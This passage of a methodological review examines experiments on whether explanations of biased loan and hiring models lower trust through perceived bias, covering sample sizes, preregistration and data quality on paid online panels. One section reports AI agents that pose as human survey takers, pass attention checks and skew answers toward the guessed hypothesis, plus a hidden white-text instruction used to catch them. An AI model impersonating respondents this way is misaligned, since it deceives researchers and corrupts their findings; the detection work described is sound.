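More participants cannot make up for too few cases. Suppose printing the numbers raises perceived bias by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but the effect varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.3, because the bar for sex is long for some and short for others. With seven applicants, the average effect has a standard error of 0.3/√7 = 0.11, even if a million people take part. The 95% interval for applicants in general is about 0.22 ± 0.28, which includes zero. With 70 applicants, the interval narrows to about ± 0.07.

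This calculation also assumes that the applicants are a random sample. Kaufman and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of education, occupations and working hours, and to include the matched man and woman. That is a good way to show people the bias, but we can't learn from it how they would react to a typical set of applicants.

Software can easily generate more cases, so each participant could see seven drawn at random from 70. This would not lengthen the survey, and the researchers could estimate how much the effect varies from one applicant to another.

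Getting enough models is harder than getting enough participants. The loan study had only one biased model and one fairer one, so adding participants would not separate the effect of fairness from the effects of other differences between the models. A better design would train perhaps 20 models at each of several levels of bias and randomly assign participants to them. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two levels of bias, and suggest finer variations for future work.

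### Deciding before looking

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting the data. For an explanation experiment, the plan should specify the main outcome, which questions make up each score, the rules for excluding participants, the unit of analysis and the sample size. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* does not mention preregistration. Its power analysis was for individual questions, but its final analysis used composite scores. The change may have been sensible, but readers cannot tell whether the researchers decided on it before seeing the results. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) examines 171 papers and provides a checklist of design details to report, which could also help researchers write a preregistration plan.

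The sample should be large enough to detect the effect that matters most. *Impact of NGOs' undercover videos on citizens' emotions and pro-social behaviors* aimed to detect a mediated effect of five percentage points with 95% probability, and used pilot data to simulate the precision of different sample sizes. Planning around the mediated effect was a good idea, but its target of a standard error below 0.030 is too lenient. An estimate of five points would be significant with that standard error, but if the true effect is five points, about half of all estimates will be smaller. Power of 95% needs a standard error of about 0.015, which requires about four times as many people.

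Testing multiple outcomes makes false positives more likely. Three experiments with three outcomes each make nine tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0056 here. With single answers and ρ = 0.5, only the gain in comprehension and the greater trust in the fairer model would pass.

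That correction is too strict for the claim about the pathway, which predicts that perceived bias and trust will both change. Two false positives are less likely than one, so a researcher who preregisters the joint prediction need only correct for the three experiments, by requiring p < 0.017 on both outcomes. The experiment with the fairer model passes this test if d is based on single answers, but not if it is based on people's totals. The other two experiments fail either way.

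## Are answers from paid online panels good enough?

Sample size calculations assume that participants read the screen, think about it and answer honestly. Many experiments on explanations recruit from online panels, which pay people to finish surveys, and people can finish without doing any of those things. Some problems with panel data distort the estimate of the display's total effect on trust. Others distort only the estimate of how much of that effect occurs through perceived bias. Still others leave both estimates correct for the participants but unreliable for anyone else.

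### What panels do well

The six-arm audit experiment would need 5,000 to 6,000 people, far more than a university laboratory could easily bring in. Prolific alone has over 200,000 participants, its chief executive writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026). At the loan study's rate of $12 an hour, a fifteen-minute survey of 6,000 people would cost $18,000 plus the panel's fee. Most participants would be laypeople, which suits a study of how ordinary applicants read a loan chart.

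Survey software can randomly assign each person to a condition when they open the survey. Panel members are volunteers and differ from the general public, but they differ in the same way in every condition, so the comparison between conditions is still fair. Researchers can make the comparison unfair by advertising each condition as a separate job. Ramírez and colleagues call this approach typical and warn that participants may prefer some conditions to others. Using a single advertisement for all the conditions avoids the problem.

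### Careless answers

The psychologist Justin Sulik said in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that 5% to 10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. If 10% of participants click at random, the display can't affect their answers, so a true effect of 0.22 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.20. Detecting it then takes about 400 people per arm instead of 325, an increase by a factor of 1/0.9², or 1.23.

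Random clicking shrinks the indirect effect more than the total effect, because it weakens both the link from the display to perceived bias and the link from perceived bias to trust. If the total effect and each link fall by a tenth, the indirect effect, which is the product of the two links, falls by 19%. The analysis will then attribute only 90% of the total effect to perceived bias, even if all of it runs through that path.

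People who give the same answer to everything cause a different problem, because most items in the loan questionnaire are worded in the model's favour. Answering "yes" or "agree" throughout gives a perceived bias score of 7 out of 28 and very high trust, while answering "no" or "disagree" throughout gives 21 and very low trust.

A small group of such people can create a false indirect effect. Suppose that among 90% of participants, perceived bias and trust are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Another 5% agree with everything, which puts them two points below average on perceived bias and two above on trust. The last 5% disagree with everything and score the opposite. Across the whole sample, the covariance is 0.1 × −4 = −0.4 and each variance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the correlation is about −0.31. If a new chart raises perceived bias by half a point among the attentive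 90%, the usual regressions will give an indirect effect on trust of about −0.14, even though the chart has no effect on trust.

A simple comparison of average trust between the arms would still correctly show no difference, so uniform answering is a much bigger problem for the mediation estimate than for the total effect. Random clicking on the loan study's four yes-or-no bias questions would do less of this kind of harm. It would give an average of 14 out of 28, close to what real participants scored, so it would mostly add noise.

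### People who give up on a difficult display

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but researchers compare only the people who finish. Suppose half of all participants are confident with charts and would report trust of 40 with either display, while the other half are less confident and would report 60. If everyone shown the bar chart finishes the survey, average trust in that group is 50. If half of the less confident people quit when they see the line graphs, 50 confident and 25 less confident people remain out of every 100, and their average trust is 46.7. The bar chart then seems to raise trust by 3.3 points, although neither display affected anyone's trust.

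Researchers can't know what the people who quit would have answered, but they can bound how much the quitting could have changed the result. If 10% of people quit the line graphs and nobody quits the bar chart, they can compare the arms twice, once without the most trusting 10% of the bar-chart arm and once without the least trusting 10%. The two results bracket the effect on people who would finish with either display, provided that anyone who would finish with the line graphs would also finish with the bar chart. If trust scores follow a bell curve, each removal moves the bar-chart arm's average by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is as large as the effect on trust in the loan study's third experiment, and in a group of 75 it takes only seven or eight extra people quitting.

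Kaufman and colleagues removed 12 of the 450 people in their original six surveys. This is reassuringly few, but *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* does not report how many were removed for each display or how many people started a survey without finishing it. Panels usually offer an abandoned place to someone else, so a group can reach its full 75 even if some people quit.

### Guessing the purpose and coming back

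Most participants could probably guess what the loan study was about after answering a question about "potentially discriminating factors" for the third time. A *demand effect* occurs when people adjust their answers to fit what they think the researchers want. If participants in both arms adjust equally, the adjustments cancel out in the total effect. The mediation estimate is more vulnerable, because a participant who guesses that bias is supposed to lower trust can adjust both ratings to fit that pattern. One test is to tell a random half of each arm what the researchers expect. If the results barely change, guessing is probably not driving them.

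Participants who have taken a similar survey before will more easily guess what a new one is testing. Kaufman and colleagues ran eleven surveys with the same seven loan cases, after two pilots with over 200 people each. Their article lists fluent English and a minimum age of 18 as inclusion criteria but does not mention barring people who had taken one of the other surveys. Anyone who had already spotted the bias in a clear chart would carry that knowledge over to a less clear one, so repeated participation weakens the total effect. Researchers can use panel IDs to block their own previous participants, but they can't block people who have seen similar charts in someone else's study, and those people may react less than an applicant seeing such a chart for the first time.

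The loans are also hypothetical. This mainly limits how far the results generalise, because a real applicant might tolerate a sexist model to get a mortgage.

### Answers written by AI

Published estimates of how many panel members use AI range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AI use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help with their answers, software agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a panel with no human involvement.

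The broadest measure of whether participants get help with their answers is whether they copy or paste anything. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants did so on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously written by a chatbot, but the 45% would also include anyone who copied an unfamiliar word to look it up.

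Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used stricter rules in a survey about drones. They mainly flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could be about 3% to 19%, but *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate in a larger sample. Of 928 people on Prolific in mid-2025, about 9% submitted text that, judging by their keystrokes, they could not have typed themselves. The Mechanical Turk figure is harder to interpret, because people who click at random will sometimes "admit" to using AI, and 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

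(Asking people about their habits gives another number again. About a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, as Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI in that particular survey.)

Counts of AI agents that take the whole survey are much lower. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which Prolific funded, tested 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were flagged as AI agents, compared with around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Mechanical Turk. (The "companies" appear to be the study's conditions, since it covered only 10 platforms.)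 The flagged answers looked more like the work of older scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates using different tests. The share of participants who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on another platform. But 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person also failed. Adjusting for this gives an estimated share of agents on Prolific of about 4%. The real share may be lower still, since people at home are probably less attentive than people with a researcher in the room.

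Prolific's detection tool might also miss some agents. In a trial, it caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, the 125 surveys came from five agents that each took the survey 25 times, so the sample is closer to five for judging how well the tool detects agents in general.

AI-written text is a relatively small risk for the loan study, because it relied on ratings and multiple-choice answers and asked only two open questions. Its results also appeared in August 2025, before companies released AI browser agents to the general public. A more likely problem is that people who outsource their writing answer the other questions badly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of other participants. All the chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly,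 so the suspected users who failed had probably clicked an answer themselves without reading. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, by contrast, people who outsourced their answers outperformed the others, though their questionnaire answers were less consistent. Such participants could score high on comprehension in a loan study without understanding the chart, which would weaken the link between comprehension and perceived bias.

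### An agent that guesses the hypothesis

Some researchers worry more about AI agents than about careless people, because agents may produce the result the researcher hopes for. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking agent from OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. The agent took on an invented person's age, income and politics, remembered its earlier answers, and passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

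Westwood also gave the agent the experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. In an earlier study with human participants, support for a strike was 50% when the target was not a democracy and 41% when it was, a gap of 9 percentage points. The agent's answers gave 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. The agent also guessed the purpose of the study in over 84% of trials. Westwood concludes that the agent inferred the hypothesis and answered to fit it. This evidence resembles an intermediate outcome test. The agent could have guessed the purpose correctly and still answered as it did for another reason, such as taking the word "democracy" more literally than people do. In a second experiment, on welfare, the agent's results exceeded those from human participants by only 3 points.

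Such answers inflate effects. If 5% of a sample were agents like this one, with a 34-point gap, and the rest were people, with a 9-point gap, the overall gap would be 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 34 = 10.25 points. An agent in the loan study would probably notice the bar for sex, report bias and then report correspondingly low trust, which would exaggerate both the total effect and the effect through perceived bias.

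Critics reply that Westwood showed only that this was possible. Rothschild and colleagues, whose reply the journal rejected, point out that completing a single survey is much easier than keeping a panel account, because the company checks identities, devices and behaviour over months. Westwood's trials do not settle this, because most skipped the part of the program that imitates typing and mouse movements. Gordon objects in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that Westwood had no human benchmark. Westwood concedes that there was no large-scale comparison with human answers, although the democracy experiment included a small one.

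Gordon works for Prolific, which has a stake in the answer, and Rothschild used to advise it. Each side has also kept back something the other would need. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify Prolific's claims because the company has not given them access to its detection tool. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run the agent against Prolific's checks, which would be more informative than another exchange of letters.

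### Why careless people are still the bigger problem

In the Prolific-funded study, differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of agents or AI-assisted answers. People also produce much of what looks like automated responding. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, and colleagues showed pictures of objects to Mechanical Turk users with a record of bad data. For objects whose names differ between American and Indian English, 96% of these users gave the Indian name ("brinjal" rather than "eggplant"). They then interviewed suspicious participants by video and found people who often spoke little English and wanted the payment.

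Westwood agrees that people rushing for the money are probably still the most common kind of fraud, but argues that they only add noise, whereas agents add bias in the direction of the hypothesis. That distinction is fair for a study that only compares average trust between arms, but not for mediation. Litman's problem respondents said yes more often than no, and in the loan questionnaire that habit produces the negative link between perceived bias and trust that the researchers predicted. On a panel like Prolific, careless people are therefore the bigger threat to the pathway for now, because there are more of them and their errors can also favour the hypothesis. This could change quickly. Gordon himself told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

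### Checks, and whom to exclude

The choice of panel probably matters more than any single check. Bradley reports that, with a 90% quality threshold, an acceptable respondent cost $8.26 on panels that recruit and manage their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other panels. These figures come from a company that sells the first kind, but independent researchers have also found poor results on Mechanical Turk.

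Different checks catch different kinds of bad respondents. A question about an impossible event, such as a meal at a restaurant that does not exist, catches participants who say yes to everything, but Westwood's agent passed every such question. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text that only software would normally read, and 16 participants in their main study followed it. Only two of the 16 had a suspicious score on Google's reCAPTCHA v3, a common test for bots. Recording keystrokes and pasted text seems to work well for open questions, but it invades privacy, and participants should know about it.

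Asking people not to use AI is also worthwhile. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though the difference could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on commercial browser agents, which they tested in February 2026. Claude completed 17 of 30 surveys without the request and none of 30 with it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, raises the possibility that a warning might give participants the idea of using AI. Blocking copy and paste is riskier. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question.

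Removing people who fail a check can do more damage than keeping them. Suppose the researcher drops everyone who fails a comprehension question about the chart. More people will fail with the line graphs, so the line-graph group will end up with an unusually high share of confident chart readers, just as if the others had quit. Removing people who take too long, skip questions or paste from a chatbot can create the same problem, since a confusing display could cause all three. Even a check in the loan study's opening tutorial would have had this problem, because each group's tutorial already used its own display.

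It is safest to exclude people before the software assigns them to an arm. Researchers can screen them with attention checks and an open question on an unrelated topic, recording keystrokes to catch pasted answers. After assignment, it is better to keep everyone, publish the number of flags in each arm, and show the results with and without the flagged people. If flags are equally common in both arms and the results barely change, the exclusions matter little.

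Researchers can also misread the signs of bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because the response times looked odd. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) compares their data with an offline dataset from a similar task and finds no basis for the suspicion. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the original team accepted that their markers were not enough to establish that bots were present, but demonstrated that AI agents could do such tasks. A researcher who excludes everyone with unusual response times might mostly be excluding real people.

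### Who is missing

Panels include few people who use loan models or are harmed by them. The loan study's 818 participants included 22 machine learning experts, or two per survey, and the questionnaire did not identify professional lenders. A loan officer would probably notice that the model has no credit history and might distrust it for that before considering its bias. A judge who uses a risk score has to justify the decision in public and may face an appeal. Perceived bias might matter much less or much more to such people than to panel members, and recruiting a larger panel would not show which.

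Rejected applicants are a different case because panels include some of them, but too few. Suppose a clear chart lowers trust by 12 points among women rejected by a lender and by 4 points among everyone else. If these women make up 5% of the panel, the average drop is 4.4 points, which greatly understates their reaction. Giving their answers more weight would correct the average in principle, but a group of 75 would include only about four of them, too few to rely on. Recruiting them separately, perhaps through a lender or a debt charity, would be slower but much more useful.

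All 19 non-binary participants in the loan study found both the biased and the fairer model discriminatory. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a dataset with only two genders may have made them feel excluded. Nineteen people, fewer than two per survey, are far too few to compare displays. There is also a measurement problem, because if everyone in a group answers yes to "Do you think this model includes potentially discriminating factors?" whichever chart they see, no chart can raise their score. The researchers could probably recruit a few hundred non-binary participants with the Prolific tools they used to balance men and women. They would then have to ask how discriminatory the model is on a graded scale, so that answers could differ.

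## Do other experiments find the same pathway?

The loan study used one biased model, seven applicants and one questionnaire. Experiments with other models and measures find some signs that explanations change trust through perceived bias, but each tests only part of the pathway. Two studies from 2026 attribute nearly all of an effect on trust to a belief other than perceived bias.

### Reassuring people about a discriminatory model

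Correll and colleagues instead added material that might keep people from noticing that their bar-exam model predicts that every Black man will fail. They randomly assigned Prolific participants to one of three displays. The small display showed little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction, the medium one added accuracy statistics, and the large one also had histograms of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates. After an attention check, 28, 27 and 28 people remained in the small, medium and large groups, and each judged eight candidates.

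Average trust was 16.8 with the smallest display, 20.1 with the middle one and 25.3 with the largest. People with the largest display agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When they misjudged a candidate, they had followed the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups.

This fits the pathway because perceived bias fell as trust rose. The average rating for racial fairness increased from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7. Of the 28 people with the smallest display, 12 described a possible problem with race or gender in their own words, more than in either of the other groups.

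The change in perceived bias is much less certain than the change in trust, though. Participants answered four questions about fairness, and only their answers about race differed significantly between groups (p = 0.035). The differences for gender (p = 0.48), bias in general (p = 0.16) and ethics (p = 0.13) could all be chance. A Bonferroni correction for four questions would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the result for race would not be significant either. The weak result for gender fits poorly with the pathway, because the model fails Black men and passes Black women, so its bias involves gender as well as race.

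Another reason for doubt is that the middle group rated racial fairness at 4.8, the same as the group shown the largest display, yet its trust was about five points lower. Adding the histograms and similar candidates therefore seems to have raised trust and agreement without making the model look fairer across races. The groups are small, and the difference in trust could be chance, but the jump in agreement is harder to explain that way.

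The additions could have raised trust in several other ways. Accuracy statistics show people that the model is usually right. The histograms made it look as if the model used grades and test scores, when it used only race and gender, and only three participants showed even a partial understanding of what drove the predictions. The similar candidates were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so participants could not see that the model predicts that every Black man will fail. People were also more satisfied with the largest display (34.2, against 26.4 for the others), and some of that satisfaction may have carried over to the model. Correll and colleagues neither manipulated perceived bias nor ran a mediation analysis, so their experiment is an intermediate outcome test with a bundled treatment.

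### Outputs that people did not expect

In a second study from 2026, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, the mediator was surprise. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm gave each applicant a suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Everyone saw both sets, in random order, and a random half also saw a bar chart showing how five features had influenced each score.

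After each applicant, participants rated how far they agreed that the algorithm had returned a value they expected. The researchers call disagreement *expectation violation*. On five-point scales, accurate scores lowered expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each extra point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about 0.45, compared with a total effect of 0.44 and a direct effect of −0.01. Expectation violation therefore seems to account for the whole effect of accuracy on trust.

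Expectation violation accounts for less of what people did. Their ratings were 12.3 points closer to the algorithm's score when that score was accurate, and expectation violation mediated only 5.3 of those points. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people also stay close to any number they have just seen, whether or not it surprises them.

The mediation result deserves some caution. The study measured surprise (expectation violation) and trust with one question each, and people answered both straight after rating the same applicant. "The value was not what I expected" may also be close in meaning to "I disagree with this value", which is already a reason to distrust it. The preregistered mediator was perceived competence. The researchers write in a footnote that they replaced it with expectation violation while preparing the paper because that made more theoretical sense as the mediator.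 The change is reasonable and they disclosed it, but they made it after collecting the data.

The bar charts did not detectably change the indirect effect on any of the three outcomes, and people who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not. The researchers had hypothesized that the charts would make wrong scores more surprising, because a user could compare each bar with the applicant's CV and see that, for example, good English had counted against her.

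Surprise and perceived bias could easily be part of the same process. Hunsicker and colleagues' algorithm underrated people regardless of group, but suppose it had underrated only women. A user who sees a strong female candidate get a low score is surprised, looks for a reason, and finds the bar for sex in the explanation. Surprise then leads to perceived bias, which lowers trust. But a user who always assumed that hiring software discriminates could perceive just as much bias without being surprised. A study that measured only one of the two would attribute some of the other's effect to it.

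### Feeling that one understands

*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, also from 2026, proposes perceived understanding as the mediator. Its 128 participants each rated seven explainability charts with and without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.26. The indirect effect through understanding was 0.239, or 94% of the total effect on trust (0.255). In an earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations from the older GPT-4o, the indirect effect was 85% of the total. Trust rose in all seven scenarios, although the rise could be due to chance in one, where a model guessed people's jobs from their biographies (0.14 points, p = 0.07).

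The researchers caution that they measured understanding but did not manipulate it. They also say that the text may have given people an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension tests in high-stakes settings. Hunsicker and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that subjective understanding increases trust. Their bar charts raised subjective understanding from 2.58 to 3.04, a larger gain than the AI-written text produced, but trust was practically unrelated to whether people had seen the charts (a correlation of −0.04).

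The AI-written text also described the system's benefits, because the prompt required the language model to end with how the system helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. In one scenario, about a model that detects defects in circuit boards, participants read that its heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That scenario had one of the largest gains in trust. Reading about the improvement could increase someone's trust in the system without helping them understand it better.

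In the loan study, people who understood the model better trusted it less. This is compatible with the 2026 study's finding because the loan study tested what people understood, whereas the 2026 study asked them how well they thought they understood. The loan study also used an unfair model, while the 2026 study did not select its models for unfairness.

Perceived bias can account for about all of an effect in one study, surprise in another and understanding in a third without contradiction, because these shares do not have to add up to 100%, even within a single study. In the earlier example where one overall opinion of the model drove both questionnaires, perceived bias appeared to mediate 80% of the effect on trust. A questionnaire on understanding that reflected the same opinion equally well would also appear to mediate 80%. With both in one regression, each would appear to mediate 44%,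 although neither belief affects trust. Researchers therefore cannot settle which belief matters just by measuring more beliefs.

### Showing people the bias itself

An older experiment skipped the explanation and varied the bias that people saw. Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021), in *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, described an app that gives a bank's customers financial advice. All 489 participants first read that the balances of customers who used it grew by 20% a year, compared with 10% for everyone else. They then saw separate figures for men and women, which the researchers randomised:

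- 20% for both
- 25% for men and 15% for women
- 30% for men and 10% for women
- 35% for men and 5% for women

The average for all users stayed at 20%, so the app did not look less effective overall as it became less fair. Most studies of fair and unfair models control for this less well.

Trust fell more as the gap grew, but after correction for multiple tests, only the largest gap differed significantly from no gap. Willingness to use the app followed a less regular pattern. With no gap, 1 of 124 people changed their answer from yes to no, compared with 9 of 121, 23 of 121, and 16 of 122 at successively larger gaps.

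Draws and colleagues did not ask how biased people thought the app was, so their experiment links displayed bias to trust but does not show whether perceived bias explains the link. They measured trust by asking whether the app "can be trusted to make correct recommendations". In the most biased version, women who used the app did worse than women who did not, so a participant could conclude that its advice to women was wrong without considering whether it was unfair.

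### Text, bars and a warning label

Gaba and colleagues varied how people learned about bias. In their first experiment, 1,326 people repeatedly chose between a fair investment model and a biased one with a higher average return. A random half read the returns for men and women as text, and the rest saw bar charts. Those who read text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bar charts. The researchers suggest that written numbers make it easy to work out the gap between men and women, while bars draw attention to the largest payoff. If so, text raises perceived bias, but the researchers did not measure perceived bias.

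Gaba and colleagues did not find the same difference between formats in their second experiment. In it, 410 people saw one of the two formats in several wordings or chart styles, and the biased model was either slightly or extremely biased. The bar charts did marginally better, with 42.7% choosing the fair model against 41.0% for text. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but the analysis treats resampled versions of the data as separate observations, and researchers can generate as many of those as they like. With about 205 people per group, a gap of 1.8 points could easily be chance, whereas a 15-point advantage for text should have been visible. Gaba and colleagues argue that the experiments are not comparable because the second used only two levels of bias. They may be right, but then the effect of text would depend heavily on how biased the model is.

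Their third experiment comes closest to manipulating perceived bias. All 209 participants saw bar charts, some with the label "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". Without a label, people chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the biased model had the label. It fell to 25.4% when the fair model had it, even though the chart beside the label showed equal returns for men and women.

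The false label is more revealing because it gave people a reason to believe the model was biased when the chart showed otherwise. It is good evidence that telling people a model is unfair changes which model they choose. It is weaker evidence that perceived bias lowers trust, because the researchers didn't check whether the label changed what people believed about the model. Everyone also saw charts with and without labels, so they could easily guess what the researchers wanted. And, as in the other two experiments, people can choose a model on principle as well as out of trust.

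### Enough information to judge

Some experiments on explanations measure a kind of fairness that is easy to confuse with the absence of perceived bias. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) told 397 people about applicants whom a lender had refused. A random quarter of the participants learned only that the lender had said no. The second group also learned which factors an automated system had considered, the third also learned how it ranked them, and the fourth also learned what changes would have led to approval.

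The mediator was informational fairness, meaning whether people felt they had received adequate information about the decision. Its average rose from 2.71 out of 5 with the least information to 3.68 with the most, and perceived trustworthiness rose from 3.01 to 3.51. The path coefficient was 0.37 from information to informational fairness and 0.78 from informational fairness to trustworthiness, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.29. The direct effect of information on trustworthiness was slightly negative, at −0.09.

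More explanation raised both fairness and trust here, but this does not necessarily contradict the loan study, because someone can feel fully informed about a decision and still think it sexist. The two beliefs may even have had opposite effects on trust in this experiment. The longer explanations listed gender among the factors, although it ranked last, and one participant who received the fullest explanation wrote, "I think gender being a factor is unfair". Perceived bias, which Schoeffer and colleagues did not measure, could therefore be part of the negative direct effect.

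### Bias that needs pointing out

Goyal and colleagues measured perceived fairness, and their charts exposed the model's bias when it used gender but not when it used the applicant's university. In both cases, the charts made people agree more with the model's biased predictions. If perceiving bias always reduced reliance, the chart with a bar for gender should have made people agree less.

After showing participants ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model was biased and showed them ten more. Some participants also learned which universities had mostly female students. Disclosing the bias did not further change fairness ratings for the model that used gender, since many people had already noticed the problem. People rated the model that used the university as less fair if they learned about the link between university and gender, or if they were told only about the bias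 but had a chart. These participants then predicted that more of the women would repay their loans, which made their decisions fairer.

So a statement about bias changed perceived bias and behaviour in the directions the pathway predicts, while a chart changed them in conflicting directions. The evidence for the statement's effect is weaker, though, because every participant was told about the bias. Part of the change between the first ten applicants and the second ten could come from practice, or from simply hearing the word "bias".

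### Which links did the experiments test?

| Study | What the researchers randomised | Perceived bias | Link tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correll and colleagues, 83 people | Amount of accurate but irrelevant material | Measured | Display to perceived bias, and display to trust | Trust 16.8 to 25.3; racial fairness 3.9 to 4.8; no clear change on three other fairness questions |
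| Hunsicker and colleagues, 218 people | Order of accurate and inaccurate scores; chart or no chart | Not measured | Accuracy to surprise to trust | Indirect effect 0.45, total 0.44; charts did not change it |
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people | Order of charts with and without AI-written text | Not measured | Text to perceived understanding to trust | Indirect effect 0.239, total 0.255 |
| Draws and colleagues, 489 people | Size of the gap between men's and women's returns | Not measured | Displayed bias to trust | Clear fall only with the largest gap |
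| Gaba and colleagues, 1,326 people | Text or bar chart | Not measured | Format to choice of model | Fair model chosen 49.8% with text, 34.8% with bars |
| Same researchers, 410 people | Text or bar chart | Not measured | Format to choice of model | 41.0% with text, 42.7% with bars |
| Same researchers, 209 people | Order of charts with a true label, a false label or none | Manipulated, not measured | Perceived bias to choice of model | 54.2% with a true label, 25.4% with a false one, 38.0% with none |
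| Schoeffer and colleagues, 397 people | Amount of information about a refusal | Not measured | Information to informational fairness to trustworthiness | 0.37 × 0.78 indirect, −0.09 direct |
| Goyal and colleagues | Chart or no chart; gender or university shown | Measured | Chart to perceived fairness, and chart to decisions | More people saw unfairness with gender but not with university; more agreement with biased predictions in both |

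None of these experiments manipulated perceived bias and then measured both the resulting change in it and people's trust in the model. The experiment with labels manipulated perceived bias but measured only choices. Correll and colleagues measured both perceived bias and trust, but they manipulated the display rather than perceived bias.

### When an explanation should lower trust

Across the wider literature, explainability and trust have a weak positive correlation. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 (0.194 elsewhere in the paper). They describe it as moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. "Weak" is more accurate, since a correlation of this size accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Because they pooled correlations, the figure does not show that adding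 an explanation raises trust.

The average also covers very different studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation ranges from about 0.01 to 0.38 in most studies. The loan study's correlation of −0.28 is far outside that range. This may be because it concerns comprehension rather than explainability, but a biased model could also produce an unusual result.

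Explanations can raise trust on average across studies and still lower trust in a biased model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a clear chart makes people feel they understand any model, which raises trust by three points. If the chart also reveals a bias, it raises perceived bias by two points, and each point of perceived bias lowers trust by four. Trust in the biased model then changes by 3 − 8 = −5 points, while trust in a fair model rises by three. If nine studies in ten use a model with no visible bias, the average effect is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = +2.2 points. A review of these studies would correctly report that explanations raise trust on average, but a chart that revealed a lender's model to be sexist would lower trust in it.

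A biased model lowers trust only if the explanation reveals the bias. Goyal and colleagues' chart of universities was accurate, but users could not see the discrimination in it without help. Correll and colleagues' largest display raised trust in a model that was as discriminatory as before. A null or positive effect on trust is therefore weak evidence about the pathway unless the researcher has checked that people saw the bias.

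It is less clear how much depends on whom the bias favours. When Gaba and colleagues' participants invested for themselves, 17.3% of men and 26.1% of women chose the fair model over a biased one that paid their own gender more. When the biased model paid their own gender less, 49.6% of men and 68.5% of women chose the fair one. Self-interest cannot be the only explanation, because people who invested for a client of unknown gender also chose the fair model less often when the bias favoured their own gender, by about 7 percentage points for men and 17 for women.

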